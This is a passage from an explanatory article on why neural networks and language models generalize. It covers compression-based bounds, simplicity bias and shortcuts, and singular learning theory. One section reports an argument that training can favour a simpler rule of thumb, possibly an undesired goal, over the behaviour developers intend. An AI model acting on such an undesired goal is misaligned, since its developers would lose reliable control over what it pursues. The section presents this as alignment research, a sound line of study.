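| 1 billion bits | 10 million | 5.9 |

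An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound in the last row gives no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and they also use the term for any bound no better than random guessing. The confidence level hardly matters, since $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3 and $L \ln 2$ is at least 693,000.

The formula also gives different bounds for real and random labels. Memorizing $n$ random yes/no labels takes about $n$ bits, so the margin is at least 0.59, which is worse than guessing. A network of the same size trained on real labels may compress to far fewer bits. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. The Oxford group's best bound was 48.5% on an easier two-class version of the task, but they used only 10,000 images.

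Any code will do if we fix it in advance, but a badly chosen one makes the bound loose. Wilson recommends the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s:

$$P(h) = \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z}$$

where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solomonoff induction is the method of predicting with this prior, by averaging over all programs and giving more weight to those that are short and have predicted well so far. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, the total loss of Solomonoff induction over the whole text is at most about 1,000 bits higher, however long the text is.

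No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because $K$ is not computable, but for the bound a compressed file is enough. A researcher can train a network by any method, compress it to $C$ bits and use $C + 2\log_2 C$ in place of $L$, where the small extra term covers the cost of marking where the file ends. (Critics charge that bounds of this kind assume what they are supposed to explain, because they take the network's compressibility as given.)

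### Making the bound informative for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first such bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They faced three obstacles. First, even GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, takes up about two billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Second, the theorem requires the loss to have an upper limit, but a language model's loss, $-\log_2 p$ for the actual next token, has none. Third, successive tokens are not independent.

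To shrink the file, the researchers started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. Training adjusted only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random procedure expanded into changes to the full set of weights. The file then had to contain little more than this list, with each number rounded to one of a few values.

To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

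$$p_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{model}} + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on a single token is at most $\log_2 500{,}000 \approx 19$ bits. The margin in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss. Because tokens depend on one another, the analysis treats each whole document as one example, which makes $n$ much smaller.

The resulting bound guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound for the same architecture trained normally was 70.76 bits. The bounds got worse when the group shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which removes most of the structure of the text. But the compressed model was poor, with a measured loss on held-out text of 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the normally trained model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

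Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models had better bounds, and they take this to disprove the claim that large models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. The evidence is thin, since models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits below the smallest model's. The bounds on how often the model's top guess is wrong stayed at around 96%.

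Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. At each position, they compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its average loss over the tokens the source might have produced there, given the preceding text. For a fixed model, this difference averages zero whatever the preceding text. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds martingales roughly as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums over independent examples. This raised the number of examples to 9 billion tokens for one dataset and 1.2 trillion for another.

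With so many examples, the group could use much larger files. They left pre-training unchanged and compressed finished models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. The models included LLaMA2, a family released by Meta that writes good text.

| Model | Tokens counted | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
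| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Although the larger models predict text better, their guarantees here are weaker because the square root in the bound grows with a model's size in bits. At two bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 billion bits, and the square root is about 0.06. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 0.20. If the loss has a range of 15 bits, the margins are about 1 bit and 3 bits, and the larger model's lower training loss does not make up the difference.

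To test whether these bounds reflect only crude statistics, such as which words are common, the group computed the same bound for tables that list how often each token follows a given run of tokens. The best table, which used only the previous token, had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4. GPT-2's bound was 7.9 bits with four tokens of context and 7.6 with 1,024, so the model has learned regularities that tables cannot store compactly. But the extra 1,020 tokens improved the bound by only 0.3 bits, so the bound mostly reflects knowledge of short-range patterns.

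### What happens as models grow

In practice, developers increase the training data along with the model's size, because the best results for a given computing budget come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and proved a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the size of the model's file per training token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The largest term is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ in the older bound and to $\mathcal{C}$ in theirs, which is smaller when $\mathcal{C}$ is below 1.

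The worked example uses 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which makes $\mathcal{C}$ about 1/9. The gap between true loss and training loss is at most the sum of four terms.

| Source of the term | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's file | $\mathcal{C} \ln V$ | 1.22 |
| Smoothing the predictions | $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ | 0.47 |
| Loss of accuracy from rounding the weights | measured | 0.10 |
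| Variation of the loss, $\Sigma$ | $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ | 0.03 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees a true loss below about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. This bound is informative but loose, because the real gap between training loss and true loss is tiny when a model sees its data only once.

Finzi and colleagues then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints. The bound improved steadily with model size. The variation $\Sigma$ followed the curve $0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so it fell from about 0.67 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. (The example in the table assumed 0.1, but a value of 0.3 would add less than 0.1 nats.) The rounding loss also shrank, but the two biggest terms did not, because $\mathcal{C}$ stays the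 same at a fixed number of bits per parameter.

They therefore also estimated the information in a model without counting its parameters. Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first token using the model's predictions, both sides train on it, and they continue in this way through the whole dataset. At the end, the receiver has the data and also the trained model. The message costs as many bits as the losses along the way add up to. Subtracting what the data would cost with the finished model leaves an upper limit on the information in the model:

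$$K(h) \ln 2 \le \sum_{k=1}^{D} \left[\text{loss on token } k \text{ when it arrived} - \text{loss of the final model on token } k\right]$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens. For the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters, trained on a hundred times as much data, contains only about ten times as much information. The information per token falls, and with it the guaranteed gap. At Pythia's sizes this method still gives worse bounds than counting rounded weights, and Finzi and colleagues expect it to overtake only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. They add that it takes the shape of the training curve as given and so does not explain why the information in the model is low.

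### Which errors the bounds limit

All these guarantees concern average error on data from the same source as the training examples. The token-by-token versions cover even less, because they limit the loss on newly sampled next tokens only for contexts already in the dataset. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually uncertain, above all at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot predict new samples well by memorizing the tokens it saw. They also estimated the loss that the theorem limits for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That comparison covers only one family of models, in which larger versions do better at nearly everything.

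The bounds give no limit for inputs of a different kind. Two models with equal training loss and equal file size get the same guarantee, even if one solves the altered brainteaser and the other repeats the memorized answer. The guarantees also depend on the source of the test text. The chat versions of LLaMA2 have weaker guarantees than the originals because the test text comes from general pre-training data, and fine-tuning for dialogue made them worse at predicting it.

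### Whether language models favour simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues tested directly for a preference for simplicity. In one test, they turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays, into small images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well even though these images had no spatial structure, and a compression bound came close to their measured test error. This suggests that an architecture built for one kind of data has a bias that is useful for other kinds.

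To test language models, they generated number sequences from short formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the size of the smallest formula that produces it using only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$. They then measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. This probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as in the Solomonoff prior, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 may have learned this preference from its training text, where simple number patterns are presumably more common than complicated ones.

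To separate the two influences, they had GPT-2 models with random weights generate sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of two. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so ten identical tokens have complexity 1 and a strictly alternating sequence has complexity 2. Simple sequences were exponentially more likely even without training, so the architecture itself is biased towards them, and training GPT-2 on text strengthened this bias. In the untrained case, though, "simple" means only "repetitive", which is very different from the regularities of grammar or arithmetic.

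In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues used similar formulas to compare learned rules with memorized facts. They trained some GPT-2 models on sequences the formulas produced and others on random sequences of the same integers, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones, as one would expect if rules take up less space in the weights than memorized lists.

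### Learning as a search for short programs

Some researchers at AI companies and in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, hold the bolder hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that reproduces given data. A "program" here is any computation that combines many small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs or earlier results. Solomonoff induction would be the ideal method, but even its approximations take exponentially long. On this hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar programs by an entirely different method.

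To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, standard methods need at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures smoothness. For 100 inputs, $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, that is $10^{50}$. Real networks handle images with a million inputs using vastly fewer, so supporters of the hypothesis argue that the functions they learn must have special structure. A function that an efficient program can compute would have such structure, because a network of moderate size can reproduce any logical circuit of moderate size. Supporters also point to the compact circuits that researchers have found inside some trained models.

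Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge two large gaps in it. First, programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, and nobody has defined exactly which program a given set of weights implements. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent, which follows only the local slope of the loss, could find short programs when every known general method of searching for them is impractically slow.

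Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied what would happen if training minimized description length directly. The quantity to minimize is

$$-\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, h)$$

The first term counts the bits for the model $h$, and the second counts the bits for the labels $Y$, given the inputs $X$. The hard part is choosing the code for the weights, since a code that does not account for some kind of regularity will not use fewer bits for a model that has learned it.

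They proved that suitable codes exist for transformers. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter that imitates a general-purpose computer, and the program it runs is placed before the input as a series of special tokens. A 500-bit program takes 500 bits plus a constant to describe, however large the transformer is. As the number of layers and the context length grow, the shortest total description comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code of this kind could achieve. The constant may be large for real datasets, and the theorem concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find.

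The researchers made the objective trainable by using a flexible code that gives weights shorter descriptions if they cluster around a few values. They tested it on parity (whether the number of 1s is even). Ordinary transformers can learn parity on their training strings but struggle with longer ones. For comparison, the researchers also built by hand a set of weights that computes parity correctly at every length tested.

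| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly favored the hand-built solution, which was over 3,000 times shorter and the only one to generalize. But gradient descent from random weights did not come close to finding it, even when minimizing description length directly. In a smaller network with a similar problem, Shaw and colleagues found a likely cause. The code, which adapts during training, had collapsed to a single broad cluster of weight values, whereas the short solution needs several narrow ones.

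## The view that data decide how simple the learned solution is

A third view is that learning involves a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A more complex solution may fit the data better, and the training data determine whether the better fit is worth the extra complexity. This view predicts how short a network's description will be, whereas a compression bound gives a better guarantee for a network with a short description but doesn't predict its length. Part of the motivation for this view came from experiments in which networks learned solutions that were too simple.

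### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label equally well but differ in complexity. In one dataset, each input consists of 50 numbers. The sign of one number determines the label. Each of the other 49 also determines it, but their ranges are split into five slabs that alternate between the two classes, so a classifier needs four thresholds instead of one.

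To see which features a trained network used, the group shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units that had 249 complex features available. None of these was a transformer, so whether transformers rely on simple features in the same way needs separate tests. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because when trained without the simple one on the same amount of data, they used the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

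The group then stacked pairs of images, placing a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

A feature like the digit is a potential shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the answer in training but not in general. If digits and vehicles stop appearing together, these networks will still follow the digit, just as confidently. They are also easier to attack, because a small change of fixed size to one feature is enough to change their answer. With a classifier that averaged $d$ features, an attacker would have to alter many of them, and the total change needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that ruined a network's accuracy on the stacked images, and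 99.3% of the perturbation's strength fell on the digit.

The preference for simple features can even lower ordinary test accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network relying on it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, but no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

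The researchers built these features into the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they define one rigorously only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens with natural data. The harm in natural data may also be less visible than a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group than on another merely because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut.

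### Bits for the model and bits for the data

If networks always chose the simplest feature, they could never learn anything subtle. The two-part code suggests when they should stop doing so. As in the objective that Shaw and colleagues minimized, the message consists of a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and the labels, encoded with the model's predictions. If the model's average loss is $\ell(p)$ bits per label, the expected length of the message for $N$ examples is

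$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

The cost of the model is fixed, and the cost of the labels grows with every example. A complex model with a lower loss therefore gives the shorter message once

$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{complex}}) - L(p_{\text{simple}})}{\ell(p_{\text{simple}}) - \ell(p_{\text{complex}})}$$

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks change features at the dataset sizes this formula implies. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits were coloured so that colour matched the label in, for example, 75% of cases, while shape determined it completely. At 75%, a model that uses colour needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label, and one that uses shape perfectly needs none. If the shape model takes 5,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it gives the shorter total description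 after about 6,200 examples.

In a second set-up, more data should make the network less reliable. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape was right only 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, which made colour useless by itself. A column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of each image revealed its group. A network that memorized all 100 patterns in this column could work out what the colour meant and predict every label, including the flipped ones, but it would fail on images with new patterns. The formula implies that a network will use shape when it has a moderate amount of data and switch to the patterns when it has more.

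Marty and colleagues found both switches. They varied how noisy the features were and how many patterns there were, and the predicted switching points correlated with those of trained networks at 0.976. Noisier colour made the networks switch to shape sooner, and more patterns delayed the switch away from shape. There can thus be a limited range of dataset sizes in which networks rely on a feature that works everywhere. With less data they use a simpler shortcut, and with more data they use a more complex, less reliable solution. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because each of its candidate models uses only one type of feature.

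The agreement is impressive, but it depends on how the researchers measured $L(p)$. They used the same accounting as Finzi and colleagues, adding up the extra loss a network incurs before it finishes learning. For each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, so a "simple" feature is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. They therefore used how quickly a network learns each feature alone to predict which one it will use when several compete. That is a real prediction, but it does not show that networks favor features with short programs. The evidence also comes only from small networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

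The formula can accommodate the networks that kept using a 95% feature. Encoding the labels with the noisy feature takes only about 0.1 bits per label, because the label is a coin toss for a tenth of the examples. If a network needs $n$ examples to learn a slab feature, and encoding each of their labels takes up to one bit, it may need as many as $10n$ examples to switch. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the slab feature when no other is available, but too small to make it switch from the noisy one.

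### The same trade-off in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, arrives at a similar trade-off from the geometry of the loss. Suppose training has found a setting $w^*$ at which the loss is locally as low as possible. How much room is there around it in which the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum? For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases, the volume shrinks as

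$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient at $w^*$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two two-parameter losses. $\lambda$ is $1$ for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a round bowl, and $1/4$ for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is flat along both axes. Making $\varepsilon$ sixteen times smaller shrinks the acceptable area sixteenfold in the bowl but only twofold in the flat case. A low $\lambda$ means the parameters need little precision, so the solution takes few bits to specify, and each halving of $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda$ bits. In a model without redundant parameters, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller, and it differs between solutions.

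The theory concerns Bayesian learning, where each region of parameter space has a weight that depends on its size and on how well its settings fit the data. This weight is the marginal likelihood that the Oxford group used, restricted to one region and adapted to models that output probabilities. With $n$ examples, a setting whose loss is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum loses a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ in weight, so only settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum still count. They occupy a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda = e^{-\lambda \ln n}$. Multiplying this by $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the loss at the minimum, gives the weight of the region. The negative logarithm of the weight is the free energy, which to leading order is

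$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one has $L = 0.09$ and $\lambda = 50$.

| Examples $n$ | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | Simple |
| 49,000 | 4,954 | 4,950 | About equal |
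| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | Complex |

The two terms are equal, $0.01\,n = 45 \ln n$, at about 49,000 examples. A Bayesian learner would switch abruptly from the simple solution to the more complex one near that point, because the posterior weights depend exponentially on these terms. At 10,000 examples, the simple solution has about $e^{314}$ times the weight of the complex one.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the two approaches are connected. There is a two-part code whose message is about $\lambda \log n$ bits longer than the shortest possible one. This is because $n$ examples are too few to distinguish between models whose losses differ by much less than $1/n$, so sending the weights more precisely than that would waste bits. The model's description, which has a fixed length in the code that Marty and colleagues used, here grows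 slowly with the amount of data. The proof assumes that examples are independent and that some setting of the network's weights matches the source of the data exactly, and neither assumption is true of a language model trained on text.

### Estimating the learning coefficient in real networks

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, but Lau and colleagues found a way to estimate it. They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and let them wander, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. Then they record how much the loss rises on average:

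$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

With 100,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 87. If many weight settings near the network's solution work almost as well, the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct answer is known from theory. No such check exists for transformers. The estimates depend on the procedure's settings, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that the sampling needs many passes through the data before it settles. Strictly speaking, $\lambda$ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one.

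Urdshals and colleagues offer indirect support from the Pythia language models. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed finer rounding. The relation was almost exactly linear over a large part of training ($R^2 = 0.98$), although the fits leave out some checkpoints. Rounding is a different procedure from the wandering used to estimate $\lambda$, so their agreement means the estimates probably capture something about how much information the weights hold. The estimates rose during training, so the models became more complex as they learned.

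In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns as its estimated $\lambda$ changes. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and used the plateaus in the estimate to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal mechanisms in each stage.

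| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | First half of an "induction circuit": attending to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second half: finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

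The model learned simple statistics first and a more general mechanism later, as expected from the trade-off. But the estimate of $\lambda$ fell in the third stage, whereas in the standard account a solution gives way to one with lower loss and higher $\lambda$. A fall in $\lambda$ can also lower the free energy if the loss doesn't rise too much. Hoogland and colleagues say, however, that no theory yet explains why such stages occur when they do.

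The training method, as well as the amount of data, affects $\lambda$ and so how complex the learned solution is. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on the same CIFAR-10 data with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimate of $\lambda$ fell and test accuracy rose, even though most of the training losses went to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes that $\lambda$ can distinguish models trained under different settings when their training losses are similar.

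### Watching a network give up a simple solution

A cleaner test needs two known solutions that compete. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 problems. Each problem pairs an input $x$ of eight numbers with an answer $y$, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights stay the same throughout a sequence, and the model has to infer them from the earlier problems. In training, the weights for each sequence always come from a fixed list of $M$ sets of weights.

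One solution is to memorize the list and work out which entry applies. This gives the lowest loss on the training distribution. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for any weights. When $M$ is large, the memorized list is more complex than ridge regression and only slightly more accurate.

With very short lists, the transformers memorized without first approaching ridge regression. With $M$ between 16 and 128, they approached ridge regression and then shifted to memorization, so longer training made them worse on weights outside the list. With $M$ of 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorizing models rose with $M$, and it passed that of ridge regression at around the smallest $M$ for which the transformers approached ridge regression before memorizing.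 This fits the free energy formula if the number of training steps is treated as $n$.

Two results do not fit. The estimate for the memorizing models stopped rising beyond $M = 32$, although a longer list should take more room to store. And according to the formula, every transformer should eventually leave ridge regression, since memorization always has a slightly lower loss, but not all of them did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity or insufficient training as possible reasons, but also allow that gradient descent may follow a different rule from Bayesian learning.

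In this experiment the simple solution generalizes, whereas in the experiments of Shah and colleagues it is the shortcut. The data therefore determine whether a preference for simplicity helps a network find the solution that generalizes or the shortcut.

### Why a less accurate solution can win

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to efforts to give AI systems the behaviour their developers intend. Suppose the training data specify that behaviour perfectly, so that no other solution has an equally low loss. One might expect enough training to produce it. But let $u$ be a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss and $v$ the intended one. A Bayesian learner prefers $u$ as long as

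$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)}{L(u) - L(v)}$$

In the example above, the right-hand side is 4,500. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a specification that runs to thousands of pages, with many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A rule of thumb that agrees with the specification in most cases may need much less information, and the cases it gets wrong may add little to the average loss. The simple solution could also be an undesired goal. They add that developers who prune or round a model's weights to run it on small devices may push it further towards the simpler solution.

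Even language models trained on trillions of tokens may not have passed such a threshold, because a rare exception hardly affects the average loss. Suppose an exception matters for one token in 10,000, and getting it right lowers the loss on that token by 1, so the average loss falls by 0.0001. If handling such exceptions raises $\lambda$ by 10 million, the simpler solution is favoured until about 2.9 trillion tokens, even if we treat every token as an independent example. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any behaviour of this kind. The argument shows that a flawless specification is not enough in principle, but it doesn't establish how often the simpler solution is favoured in practice.

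Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theory concerns Bayesian learning, and that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. They take the work on ridge regression as evidence that the effect also occurs in ordinary training. Fine-tuning sets are small, which favours simple solutions, but the pre-trained model already contains much of what a complex solution needs. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training therefore lets a model adopt complex features with less data, but they did not test this.

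### Tasks that the usual bias fits badly

How easily a solution can be represented also depends on the network. Teney and colleagues (2025) changed this directly by designing activation functions for particular datasets. They defined each function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. Repeating this from new random weights kept the function from suiting only one network.

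The new activation functions hardly helped classify images. But when the network had to output the class of the same images as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the ReLU networks did clearly worse and the new functions brought clear gains. Accuracy rose with the complexity of the learned function in this version of the task but not in ordinary classification. So how much simplicity is appropriate depends on the form of the answer as well as on the images.

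On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes/no questions. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. In tabular data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps. But the best level of complexity varied across the datasets, and simple functions did best on some of them.

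The largest difference came on 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division. A single activation function learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU and 54.0% for functions designed for each task separately. On one of the addition tasks, the networks learned about ten times as fast and largely skipped "grokking", the long delay that often separates fitting the training data from generalizing. Teney and colleagues infer that the delay comes from a mismatch between the task and the network's bias.

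They also repeated the test of digits and photographs with ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. With the same training data, one activation function moved the network towards the photographs and another moved it towards the digits. But with enough further training the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler digits again, so the new function only delayed the shortcut.

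The outer loop optimized accuracy, not complexity, so the new activation functions may have helped in other ways too. On one set of images, networks with equally complex solutions differed in accuracy depending on their activation function, so complexity is only part of what makes a bias suitable. All the networks were also small and fully connected. Teney and colleagues offer only a conjecture about transformers. The first layer of a language model assigns each token its own list of numbers, and this assignment can be as irregular as the data require. The layers above it could then be biased toward simple functions of those numbers without making the whole model simple.

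## The view that equal test loss leaves language model behaviour unexplained

A trade-off between simplicity and fit can determine which solution is favoured when some fit the data better than others. But two language models can have the same training and test loss and differ in abilities that people care about. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that theories of generalization leave such differences unexplained because they only address why test loss is low.

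Since the random-label experiment, theorists have mostly asked which of the many models that fit their training data exactly also have a low test loss. Language models train on so much text that their training and test losses are both low. Reizinger and colleagues therefore want theorists to study the saturation regime, in which several models all reach the lowest possible test loss but can still behave differently. (The lowest possible loss is above zero because even a perfect model cannot predict every next word with certainty.) The term comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Theorists would then need to explain why models continue unfamiliar prompts sensibly, can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and adapt well to fine-tuning.

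Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if no amount of data can determine it. In the three-bit example, the answers on the unseen inputs are non-identifiable if the source never produces those inputs.

### Prompts that never occur in training

The main example in the paper is a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". Every string obeys two rules: the counts are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, but a model can still follow the counting rule by continuing with "bb". Reizinger and colleagues call this "rule extrapolation".

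Training gives no reason to do so. If $p(cx)$ is the probability that a training string begins with the prefix $c$ followed by the token $x$, a model $q$ has the expected loss

$$L(q) = -\sum_{c,\,x} p(cx)\,\log q(x\mid c)$$

For $c$ = abaa, every $p(cx)$ is zero, so the model's predictions after "abaa" contribute nothing to the sum. The model still makes a prediction there, and any prediction gives the same loss.

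Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on all such strings of up to 256 symbols, then tested the models on every eight-symbol prompt that has no grammatical completion. For comparison, they trained two more sets of models with extra strings that broke the ordering rule. The "helpful" strings had equal symbol counts, and the "poisoned" ones had one symbol too many.

| Training data | Validation loss | Counting rule kept (average) | Range across runs |
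|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| With poisoned strings | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With helpful strings | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The extra strings explain how the second and third sets of models behave. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, because nothing in the ordinary data explains it.

They take chance performance to be zero, which is what untrained networks scored, but that baseline is too low. Of the 251 test prompts, 69 already have four of each symbol, so a model that always stopped at once would score 27.5%. All the ordinary transformers did better than that. A model that only added b's until the counts matched would fail whenever the prompt had more b's than a's. It would succeed on 158 prompts and score 62.9%, exactly the top of the observed range. The best of these transformers may therefore have learned a one-sided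 version of the counting rule.

### In-context learning and rare prompts

In real training text, most prompts have some small probability of occurring, so with infinite data only one model would have the lowest loss. But a model could come extremely close to that loss and still lack an important ability. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning.

They start from an earlier theorem by Xie and colleagues about an artificial source of text, which picks a hidden topic for each document and then generates the document by a random process that depends on the topic. A model $p$ that matches this source exactly will answer a question correctly if the prompt contains enough solved examples. The proof constructs a second model $q$:

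1. After a prompt with $n$ solved examples, $p$ gives the right answer the highest probability and some wrong answer the second highest.
2. $q$ copies $p$ everywhere except after such prompts, where it makes the wrong answer slightly more probable than the right one.
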